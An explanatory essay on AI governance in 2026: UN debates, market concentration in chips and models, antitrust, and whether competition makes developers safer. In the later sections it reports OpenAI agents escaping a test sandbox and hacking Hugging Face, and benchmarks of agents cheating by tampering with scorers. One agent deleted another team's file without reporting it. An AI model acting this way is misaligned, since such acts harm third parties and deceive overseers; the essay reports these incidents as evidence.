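# Regulation, market competition and the question of a global AI supervisory body

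## What is the dispute about, and who takes which side?

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These companies are called frontier developers, and they include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Many people think frontier developers need some outside check, but they disagree about which kind. Some trust competition, because they think a company whose customers can leave has to treat them well. Others want national governments to make and enforce rules. A third group wants an international body to check the companies, or the national regulators themselves, against agreed standards.

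### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke to the UN Security Council at a meeting that France had convened. They asked governments for safeguards. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), they also asked the world to keep the power of AI from concentrating in one company or country. Altman told the Council that AI could not be democratic if "labs in San Francisco alone" made the most important decisions (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

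Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists fairly modest requests from Altman and Amodei. Altman wanted common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models, quick and accurate reporting of AI incidents, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could warn one another. Amodei, who had published an essay on slowing AI development earlier that month, proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to be able to assess frontier models and verify commitments, and he wanted shared tests for misuse and loss of control, with a notification system for serious incidents. In Xinhua's account, neither asked for an agency that could forbid the release of a model.

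Even so, the United States rejected global oversight. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". President Donald Trump had been blunter in the General Assembly the day before. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he used that phrase for proposals for international oversight and refused to "stifle growth" of something he expects to outdo the industrial revolution. He added that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there. This last argument appeals to competition between states, which differs from the economist's case for competition between firms because a country could keep its lead with a single national champion and no domestic rivals.

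Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, argued that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against blocs that force others to take sides, and against "digital hegemony" by major powers he did not name. His alternative was open-source models, which Chinese developers favour. In AI, the term usually refers to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify the models. China also wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that at a later Council debate, Fu urged states to support the UN as the main channel for governing technology.

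Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were right to tell governments that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". He promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a single set of global standards. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had made the same pledge in the General Assembly. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, he offered Britain as an honest broker there and argued that elected governments should take the fundamental decisions. Britain has so far given few details of its plan. In late November the Foreign Office put them off until after the G20's Miami summit, as recorded in a parliamentary question and answer, Collins and Elmore's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later, the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), announced the principle Burnham wants other nations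 to support: humans must always retain control over AI systems.

On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers representing 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement initiated by Norway and Finland. Eleven of the 20 countries are European; the rest include Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. The President of the Republic of Finland published the statement as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It calls on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts, but does not specify who would compel them to do so. The signatories also asked UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution for AI. Roytburg describes the measures they urged as binding, though the text is a little softer than that. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India were not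 among the signatories a day later, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Three kinds of concentrated power

Nearly everyone at the Council table opposed concentrated power, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. In general, AI power is concentrated when a few companies or states control AI systems, or the inputs those systems need, and others cannot easily escape or replace that control. What they control matters because a remedy that works for one kind of power can leave another untouched.

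The most familiar kind of power is control over prices and access. A developer decides what its model costs, who may use it and on what terms, and a customer with no comparable alternative has to accept. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, an American company whose website developers use to share models, had this partly in mind when he told the Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI". That includes the lead that a handful of firms have over the public and that a handful of states have over all the others. Kratsios replied to such worries that America wants its allies and partners to share in the benefits. The offer may well be sincere, but a country that depends on it has access only for as long as the supplier wishes. Competition reduces this kind of power, since a second supplier of equal quality limits what the first can demand. Open-weight models reduce it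 further, because anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy and run it without the developer's permission.

Power over safety decisions is different from market power. Someone has to decide how long to test a model, how much risk to accept and when to release it, and the consequences may reach people who have never used the product. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Hugging Face, Delangue's company, had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. A developer does not need a large market share to hold this power, since a firm with two per cent of the customers could still release a model that helps someone build a weapon. More competition might therefore reduce overpricing while increasing the number of firms able to make a disastrous decision, though whether rivalry would make each firm more or less careful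 is a separate question. The problem is more acute with open weights, because a developer that has published a model cannot recall the copies.

The dispute is also about political power, meaning the ability to use AI, or control of it, to shape what voters believe, influence lawmakers, watch opponents or dominate other states. Both companies and governments can hold this power. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres warned the Security Council in November that AI-driven falsehoods were already feeding polarisation, a danger that could come from either. Government regulation is an awkward remedy, because an official who can block a company's product also has power over the company. In the United States, for example, Trump wrote on social media after Amodei's essay appeared that his administration had great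 criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and he singled out Amodei by name. Roytburg notes that the Pentagon had previously designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it regards as a security problem. Whether or not Anthropic deserved the label, a critic of government policy might have reason to fear a licensing office.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, named three threats in his briefing to the Council: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems. Much of the dispute arises because measures against one threat can make another worse. Giving everyone access to capable models weakens the few who now control them, but it also helps anyone who wants to misuse them. Restricting the models to a few supervised companies has the opposite effects.

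### The remedies

Economists would call the damage to Hugging Face an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Externalities make it hard to leave safety decisions to the market. Market discipline is the pressure on a firm from rivals, and from customers and investors who can go elsewhere. If an escaped AI agent breaks into someone's systems, that person may have no dealings with the agent's developer and so no business to withdraw.

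One possible response is self-regulation, where a firm or industry writes and enforces its own rules. Altman and Amodei both said that their companies would slow the release of new models if they recognised a threat, and Altman added that OpenAI had done so before without waiting for others. ABC News pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week after they first called for a slower pace. This does not prove that either company broke its word, because the promise applies only when the company sees a threat. The usual objection to self-regulation is that the company makes that judgement itself.

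Prior regulation sets rules that a company must meet before or while it offers a product, whether or not any harm has occurred. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, wants such rules for AI. In *Statement*, the institute's response to the UN meetings, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to adopt licensing immediately, so that companies would have to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it and again before they release it. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. If a developer's AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital could sue for the cost. Aguirre wants liability too, and would add criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm. These demands are addressed to individual national governments, since someone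 can think the danger is global without thinking that the first step is a global body.

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, is the law against monopolisation, harmful mergers and agreements between competitors. If one frontier developer tried to buy another, antitrust authorities could try to block the purchase.

### Why "regulation versus competition" is a poor description

*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), a Reuters report on the Council session, presents the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to market forces. Competition also depends on the state, although people often present the two as alternatives. Firms frequently do better by merging with their rivals or fixing prices with them than by competing. Antitrust law restrains them by letting officials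 investigate companies and courts impose fines, forbid mergers and occasionally break a company up. Anyone who wants competition to restrain AI companies is therefore also asking for state intervention. Antitrust officials try to keep rivals in the market, while safety regulators would tell all of them what they may release.

These tasks can conflict. If the leading developers agreed to delay their next models until safety tests had caught up, a safety regulator might welcome the delay. An antitrust authority could see the agreement as a cartel, since competitors would be agreeing to withhold a product that customers want. Safety rules can also increase or reduce competition. If every developer had to publish comparable test results, customers could choose between them on safety, but an expensive licence might drive smaller developers out of the market.

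The speakers also don't fall into two camps. Delangue asked for more open-source AI, which would increase competition, but in the same speech suggested compulsory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. China's position is similarly mixed. The American government rejects global rules while claiming extensive power over companies at home. It is more informative to ask who would make a given decision (customers, a court, a national agency or an international body) and which kind of power that decision is meant to limit.

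### Forums, panels, standard-setters and supervisors

People also group international AI bodies together, although most existing ones have no power to check anything. A forum is a place where governments talk and may agree. One example is the G20, which B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) describes as 19 countries plus the European Union and the African Union, which meet to discuss global economic and financial problems. Another is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Guterres says is meant to give every country a voice. A forum's agreements have practical effect only if its members carry them out.

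In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, to assess evidence and give all countries the same evidence to work from. Two days before the Security Council session, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". It cannot order companies to act on its warnings.

A standard-setter defines what counts as adequate, such as which tests a model should undergo and how to score the results. Altman mainly asked for this kind of work. Standards are often voluntary until a legislature puts them into law or a customer puts them into a contract, and the body that writes them may not check who follows them.

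A global supervisory body would check AI developers or national regulators against agreed standards. To do so with any confidence, it would need the power to test models, read internal records and perhaps visit data centres, even if the company objects. It would also need a way to respond to failed inspections. The institution proposed in the September call falls somewhere between these types. The call's signatories want it to set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. That would make it a standard-setter and a forum, but leaves open whether it would also be a supervisor. To "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors, or it could mean publishing a method and letting each state inspect its own companies. Guterres's later call for a framework with "credible and independent oversight" is similarly ambiguous.

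The distinction also helps clarify the American refusal. Kratsios objected to a new global governance structure, and a supervisor with inspectors would plainly be one. The United States still takes part in forums and is hosting the Miami summit that the British government is waiting for.

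## How concentrated is AI power, and does competition check it?

Competition restrains a supplier only if customers can go elsewhere, and in AI that depends on which part of the supply chain they buy from. A chatbot is an application built on a trained model, which runs on specialised chips in a data centre. The data centre often belongs to a company that made neither the model nor the chips. Customers could have plenty of choice among applications and still depend indirectly on a single chip designer.

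### How economists measure concentration

Antitrust officials usually start by measuring concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares, in per cent, of all the firms in a market. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the HHI is 3,000. If the largest firm were split in half, its 1,600 would become two lots of 400, and the index would fall to 2,200. A monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring gives large firms disproportionate weight, so a market of 31 firms, one with 70 per cent and thirty with 1 per cent each, still scores 4,930.

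The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, the two American antitrust agencies, issued merger guidelines in 2023 and kept them after the change of administration in 2025. The guidelines class a market as highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800, a fairly strict threshold, since a market of five equal firms would score 2,000. The agencies presume that a merger will harm competition if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, though the companies can try to rebut the presumption. In the example, a merger of the two smallest firms would raise the index by 400 points.

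The result depends on how one defines the market and on whether one counts revenue, usage or capacity. The HHI also does not capture a company's presence in several connected markets, which matters a good deal in AI.

### Chips and data centres

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. In 2023 it had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 2026) puts Nvidia's current share of AI computing power at about 60 per cent. These figures don't show a trend, because the later one covers all kinds of AI chips, including the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs. Still, a firm with 60 per cent of a market adds 3,600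 to the HHI by itself, twice the American threshold.

Nvidia's largest customers have the motive and the money to stop buying its chips. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, calculated that Nvidia's data-centre sales came to $107.6 billion in a single quarter. Of this, $60.1 billion came from the hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies, which are designing their own chips to replace Nvidia's. The remaining $47.5 billion came from frontier developers and smaller cloud companies, which make no competing chips.

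Some of these buyers are turning to Google instead. In one week of October 2026, OpenAI said that it planned to buy Google's TPUs, and Oracle became the first major cloud company other than Google to offer them. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic's filing to go public linked roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments to the same chips. This is competition for Nvidia, but Google also runs one of the largest clouds and trains Gemini, a direct rival to ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore rely less on Nvidia but more on Google, which competes with them.

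Ownership of the data centres is less concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, which warns that its data miss some owners. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* shows that Google has the largest share, around a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022. About three-quarters of that share runs on Google's own chips, so Google both designed and owns a little under a fifth of the total. If the other four companies held equal parts of the remaining 46 per cent, the five would contribute about 1,150 to the HHI. Small owners would add a little more, but the index would probably stay below 1,800.

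The trend is towards concentration, however, and entry is expensive. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. A newcomer has to raise comparable sums or rent computing power from the companies it hopes to challenge. For now there is capacity to rent, because frontier developers probably don't use most of the world's AI computing power. But Epoch AI thinks the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years, leaving less for everyone else.

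### Frontier models

Choice among models has grown quickly. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. By its count, the number of developers whose models offer the best performance available at their price rose from two to eight in three years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the leading models as now "nearly indistinguishable from one another". Almost all of them come from the United States or China, so a government elsewhere may have eight suppliers to choose from, all based in those two countries.

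Nobody has a complete count of who uses which model. The most detailed public evidence comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by four economists, two of them at Microsoft and one with a post at Amazon. They collected data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. They also used records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which show how much individual firms used each model between July 2023 and June 2025. They measured use in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. AI companies also charge by the token.

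To measure prices, the economists grouped models by their scores on standard tests and tracked the cheapest model in each group. The price of performance at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Three of the four economists published a second version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, using only OpenRouter data. They attribute the fall to leaner models, more efficient hardware and competition, in a passage quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. They compare it with American telephone deregulation, which took 15 years to cut the price of a long-distance call by about 90 per cent. The OECD's index of quality-adjusted prices fell much less, by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. That index covers the whole market for language models, while the thousandfold figure tracks only the cheapest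 model at a fixed level of performance.

The average price that customers pay per token has barely moved, though, because they keep switching to better models. The developers of closed models, whose parameters are not public, also rarely cut a price once they have set it. Anthropic, for instance, launched Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price as the model it replaced. In an average week, price changes affected models accounting for 0.9 per cent of closed-model usage, against 10.5 per cent of open-weight usage. Competition has made last year's capabilities very cheap. Customers who need the best current model also get more for the same money, but they have seen much less price competition.

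Prices fall furthest for open-weight models. In a regression covering 152 models, Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 87 per cent cheaper (the paper rounds this to 90) than closed models with the same test score, after allowing for other features such as how much text a model can take in. They are cheaper because any company with suitable chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. At least ten companies were doing so for each of 14 such models, whereas most closed models had one seller.

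Despite the discount, most customers on OpenRouter kept paying for closed models. Open-weight models' share of usage rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent in December. (The paper's introduction says their share stayed below 30 per cent, which doesn't match its detailed results.) Buyers may see differences in quality that the tests miss, or they may worry about privacy and customer support. A price gap this large could hardly last if customers regarded the two kinds of model as interchangeable, so open-weight models only loosely limit what closed developers charge.

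The leading AI models and developers change quickly. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had about 60 per cent of usage on OpenRouter, and none of them had existed in February. Among developers, Anthropic's share peaked at 50 per cent early in the year, Google's passed 40 per cent around the middle, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took share from both after August. But a developer often keeps its position when one of its models loses popularity. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival developers' models hardly changed. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* notes that older models often keep users even on OpenRouter, where switching is easy. Experimenting may be harder than it seems, or firms may have built their software around one model's behaviour.

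The Azure records support the same conclusion. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 per cent in mid-2025, but most of the firms with several models still sent over 90 per cent of their usage to one. The economists infer from this that firms experiment with second models more than they rely on them. Competition could still discipline providers, since a firm that has tested an alternative can more credibly threaten to leave. Azure data are an imperfect measure of competition between providers, because OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used there at the time. A firm using two OpenAI models would count as having alternatives, while a firm using one OpenAI model on Azure and an Anthropic model elsewhere would not.

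### What OpenRouter can and cannot represent

OpenRouter's users are mostly app developers, disproportionately start-ups and other young companies. Programming made up nearly half of recent usage in the study. Role-play with invented characters made up about 15 per cent. In *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier paper on the same marketplace, Fradkin (2025) points out that the data exclude everyone who uses ChatGPT directly, as well as some popular programming tools. OpenRouter is also small. Fradkin estimated its revenue at over $200,000 a day in April 2025, or roughly $75 million a year. The investment firm Menlo Ventures put businesses' annual spending on this kind of access at $8.4 billion by mid-2025, so OpenRouter probably handled around one per cent of it.

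The OpenRouter data are good evidence on list prices, since OpenRouter takes these directly from the sellers. They also show what customers do when switching is about as easy as it can be. If those customers stay loyal to one developer's models, a bank that has spent a year fitting a model into its systems is probably at least as loyal. But Demirer and colleagues warn against treating the shares in the data as shares of the world market.

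With that caution, OpenRouter looks concentrated by the usual standard. The largest developer had between 25 and 50 per cent of usage during 2025, and the second had 15 to 30 per cent. For many individual uses, including programming and health, the HHI was between 3,000 and 5,000. For translation it was close to 8,000, about the same as in a market where one firm has 89 per cent and another has 11. The index for all uses together was lower because different developers lead in different fields.

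### The industry's case

In November 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade association, published a report it had commissioned from the consultancy RBB Economics. CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026) summarises the evidence as "consistent with effective competition" and favours vigilance over broad regulation in advance. The association's members include technology companies that such regulation would affect, which is a reason to check the argument closely, but the figures are still useful.

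Jones (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive*, lists the main signs of competition. The top place on a well-known ranking of coding models changed hands 13 times in 22 months. In 2025, 28 firms launched more than 90 models. The price of GPT-4-level performance fell by 98 per cent in three years, from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40, though Demirer and colleagues found a larger fall. Among companies that buy AI, 78 per cent use at least two families of models. This is more encouraging than the Azure result, because two families normally means two developers, but it does not measure how much firms use the second.

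RBB reports that the three biggest American model developers' combined share of usage on a large gateway for software developers fell from 72 per cent in June 2025 to 29 per cent a year later. This is strong evidence that customers will move, and it is more recent than anything in the Demirer study. It is weaker evidence about income, which pays for a developer's next model, because usage shares can greatly understate income. If the gateway counts tokens, and the other 71 per cent went to models at a tenth of the price, the three companies would still have collected about 80 per cent of the spending. That figure is an illustration, and the true one is probably lower because some of the rivals surely charge more than a tenth.

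Applications are the most open part of the supply chain. Start-ups took about 63 per cent of revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36 per cent a year earlier, and at least ten AI products now bring in more than $1 billion a year. Many of these companies are less independent than the figures imply, because they rent their models from frontier developers that can raise prices or launch competing products. Shortages further down the chain also affect customers. When Anthropic limited usage at peak hours, an academic at the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026) saw it as a sign of how expensive it is to maintain quality and access when demand surges.

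One of RBB's points arguably supports the view that AI power is concentrated. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese total. This doesn't show that American firms face strong competition, though it may be proof of American leadership, as CCIA claims. Stanford HAI describes AI investment as heavily concentrated in a small number of countries, companies and deals.

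### Why concentration might last

The main argument that AI power will stay concentrated starts from the cost of training. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that AI has large economies of scale, meaning that the cost per customer falls as a firm grows. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train. A developer with 100 million customers needs $10 from each to recover the cost, while a rival with 5 million needs $200. Both must also pay to run the model, but the larger firm can charge less and still have more left to spend on its next one. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that the leading developers compete fiercely, but they worry that a few firms may come to dominate the market as training becomes more expensive.

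Rapid turnover is consistent with this, because companies have to keep spending to stay ahead when a lead lasts only a few months. On OpenRouter, the number of closed-model developers stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number of open-weight developers grew to 75. Competition at the top may be intense because so few companies can afford to enter. A lead could also become self-reinforcing, since the leader collects the most user data and can use its best model to help build the next one. That hasn't happened so far. The OECD's count of frontier developers has risen, and latecomers can build on open-weight models.

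The evidence so far favours the optimists on models, but their case is much weaker on inputs. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, concluded that many of their concerns from two years earlier had proved justified, and that computing power remained the most serious bottleneck. They concluded this despite what they call a dramatic increase in the use of efficient open-source models, because users of those models still need chips.

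In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton study how market power in AI would affect everyone else. Suppose an office pays a clerk $40,000 a year, and an AI service that costs $5,000 a year to provide could do the same work. If several suppliers compete, the price should fall towards $5,000, and the office and its customers gain. A single supplier could charge $39,000 and the office would still switch, so the clerk would lose the job and the supplier would keep almost all of the saving. If the supplier is foreign, the profit also leaves the country. The OECD similarly notes that countries without their own AI industry can become more productive by importing AI but would capture little of the profit.

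Vertical integration, where one company operates at several stages of the supply chain, makes competition harder to assess. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and distributes them through its own products. Such integration can lower costs, and it has given Nvidia its most serious competitor. It also lets a company favour its own products, for example by bundling a model with office software that customers already have. A cloud company could offer a rival developer worse terms than it gives its own researchers, and this would not show up in the HHI for each separate market.

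### Nvidia, Hugging Face and the pace of antitrust

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, 20 days before Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, spoke to the Security Council. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million open models, and over 18 million developers use it, according to the Taiwanese news report *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). Nvidia presents the purchase as support for an open alternative to closed developers such as OpenAI. *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (Axios, 2026) describes the purchase as part of Nvidia's push to dominate the software and tools around its chips.

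Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would barely change the HHI in any market, because Nvidia sells chips and Hugging Face distributes models. The concern is that one business could help the other. The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia would gain control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Hugging Face could, for instance, give more prominence to models that run best on Nvidia's chips, which would make a rival's chips less attractive even if those chips were better. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and neutral between hardware makers. In *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expects that promise to become the central issue in the antitrust reviews. The promise may well be sincere, but someone would have to monitor Nvidia's compliance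 for years.

Antitrust authorities can act early here because they review large mergers before the deals close. Nvidia hopes to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. By late October 2026 the Justice Department had not announced a second request, the formal demand for documents that opens an in-depth review. A company can sometimes get much of the benefit of an acquisition without buying a rival. Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a chip start-up, and recruited its engineers. The Justice Department has examined that arrangement too.

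Cases against an existing monopoly move much more slowly. *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) notes that the Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's wider conduct for years. *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍), a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting, adds that the inquiry began under President Biden. Officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. The department has not sued, and an investigation doesn't prove wrongdoing. American law allows a company to hold a monopoly won with better products, so a successful case might stop particular practices without changing Nvidia's market share much.

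The American case against Google's search monopoly took almost five years to reach a decision on remedies. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, a judge found that Google had broken the law in August 2024, and the court decided on remedies in September 2025. By then AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines, and the judge cited this as a reason for restraint. Defenders of the market could argue that Google faced new competition before the court imposed any remedies. A critic could answer that Google had kept its monopoly profits in the meantime and had spent some of them on AI.

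*Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous 'Taxonomy Trap'* (Peters, 2026) sets out CCIA's argument that the European Union should use ordinary competition law, a slower method, against AI companies after a problem appears, rather than the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA gives the largest digital platforms rules to follow in advance. The OECD points out that acting early can hamper innovation and acting late can let a dominant position harden. How much delay matters probably depends on the layer of the AI industry. A five-year case about the leading model would be pointless if the leader changes every few months. Nvidia's lead in chips has outlasted a change of president, so a late ruling there might still do some good, although Nvidia's customers will have signed long contracts by then.

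### Why low prices don't show that power is dispersed

Falling prices are good evidence that developers compete for customers, but a powerful supplier controls more than price. When chips are scarce, Nvidia's choice of who gets them first can matter more to a customer than the price. A developer can also reserve its most capable model for selected partners, and the OECD lists such selective access among the risks to competition. A hospital that pays very little for a model still has no say in what the developer changes or when it withdraws the model. Low prices might even increase the developer's influence, because more people come to rely on the product.

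Investors can also discipline a company, in principle, by replacing managers who behave badly. At Anthropic, which filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, they will have almost no power to do so. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share held by a company of theirs, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined.

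The founders can also give away most of their wealth in the company without losing that vote, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent. A controlling owner normally loses money on a bad decision along with the other shareholders, but this restraint will weaken as the founders give away their shares. Their control ends only once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Investors have some influence before they buy, because Anthropic needs their money to cover its computing bills and they can refuse or offer less. Once they own shares, they can sell if they are unhappy, which may lower the share price but leaves the founders in control.

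A reasonable argument for this structure is that managers who can't be outvoted are free to delay a risky model even if shareholders want it released quickly. But the same voting power would protect them if they released it too soon.

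## Does competition make AI companies safer or more careless?

Competition can make AI companies safer because customers can leave a developer whose products are unsafe. A bank whose AI agent deletes records will look for a better agent, and other banks that hear about it may stay away. If outsiders test the products and publish the results, buyers can avoid the worst ones before anything goes wrong. But safety work takes time, and a developer that spends three more months on testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. This could lead to a race to the bottom, in which firms lower their standards one after another for fear of falling behind.

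### When buyers reward safety

Amodei believes that competition can also produce a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. By his account, those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice, and customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, though it is plausible that scarce researchers have more influence over a developer than most customers do. He also admits that a company does most to improve other companies' practices when it is in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

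Customers can reward safety only if they can compare products. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work or crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a file store shared by several teams, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

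On Gray Swan's list, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, so a buyer can't judge a model by its maker alone. Rankings can also change between tests. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on cheating in its cybersecurity tests. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11 to 14 per cent of those tests and two Anthropic models in 8 to 9 per cent. That puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, the reverse of their order at the top of Gray Swan's list. UK AISI tested earlier models on different tasks, so OpenAI may simply have improved since then.

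No usage figures yet cover the period after the tracker's launch, so nobody knows whether customers will switch models. A researcher would have to compare each model's usage before and after publication, allowing for changes in price and capability. The Azure records suggest a modest response, since most firms with several models still relied mainly on one. Large buyers could have more effect. The tracker is partly meant to help businesses judge the risk of adopting a model, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A bank, for example, could write a maximum cheating rate into its contract.

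Market discipline works best on faults like cheating, because the buyer usually suffers from them. Buyers have less reason to want safeguards against misuse. An accountant gains nothing when a chatbot refuses to help with a biological weapon, and someone who wants such a weapon would prefer a chatbot that agrees. Ordinary customers may even dislike the safeguards if these sometimes block legitimate questions. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, compared four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that the cost of defeating their safeguards varied widely. All four developers compete for many of the same customers, but competition has evidently not brought the weaker safeguards up to the level of the stronger ones.

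A model can also do damage before it has any customers, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Unless the law makes a developer pay for harm to others, the main market penalty for such an incident is a loss of reputation. That loss may be substantial if customers conclude that the developer is generally careless.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, sets out the pessimistic case mathematically. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Luck determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe, so a team that wins with a level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a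 disaster, which would harm every team equally.

Each team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Enmity might be fairly low between two American companies and higher between two hostile states.

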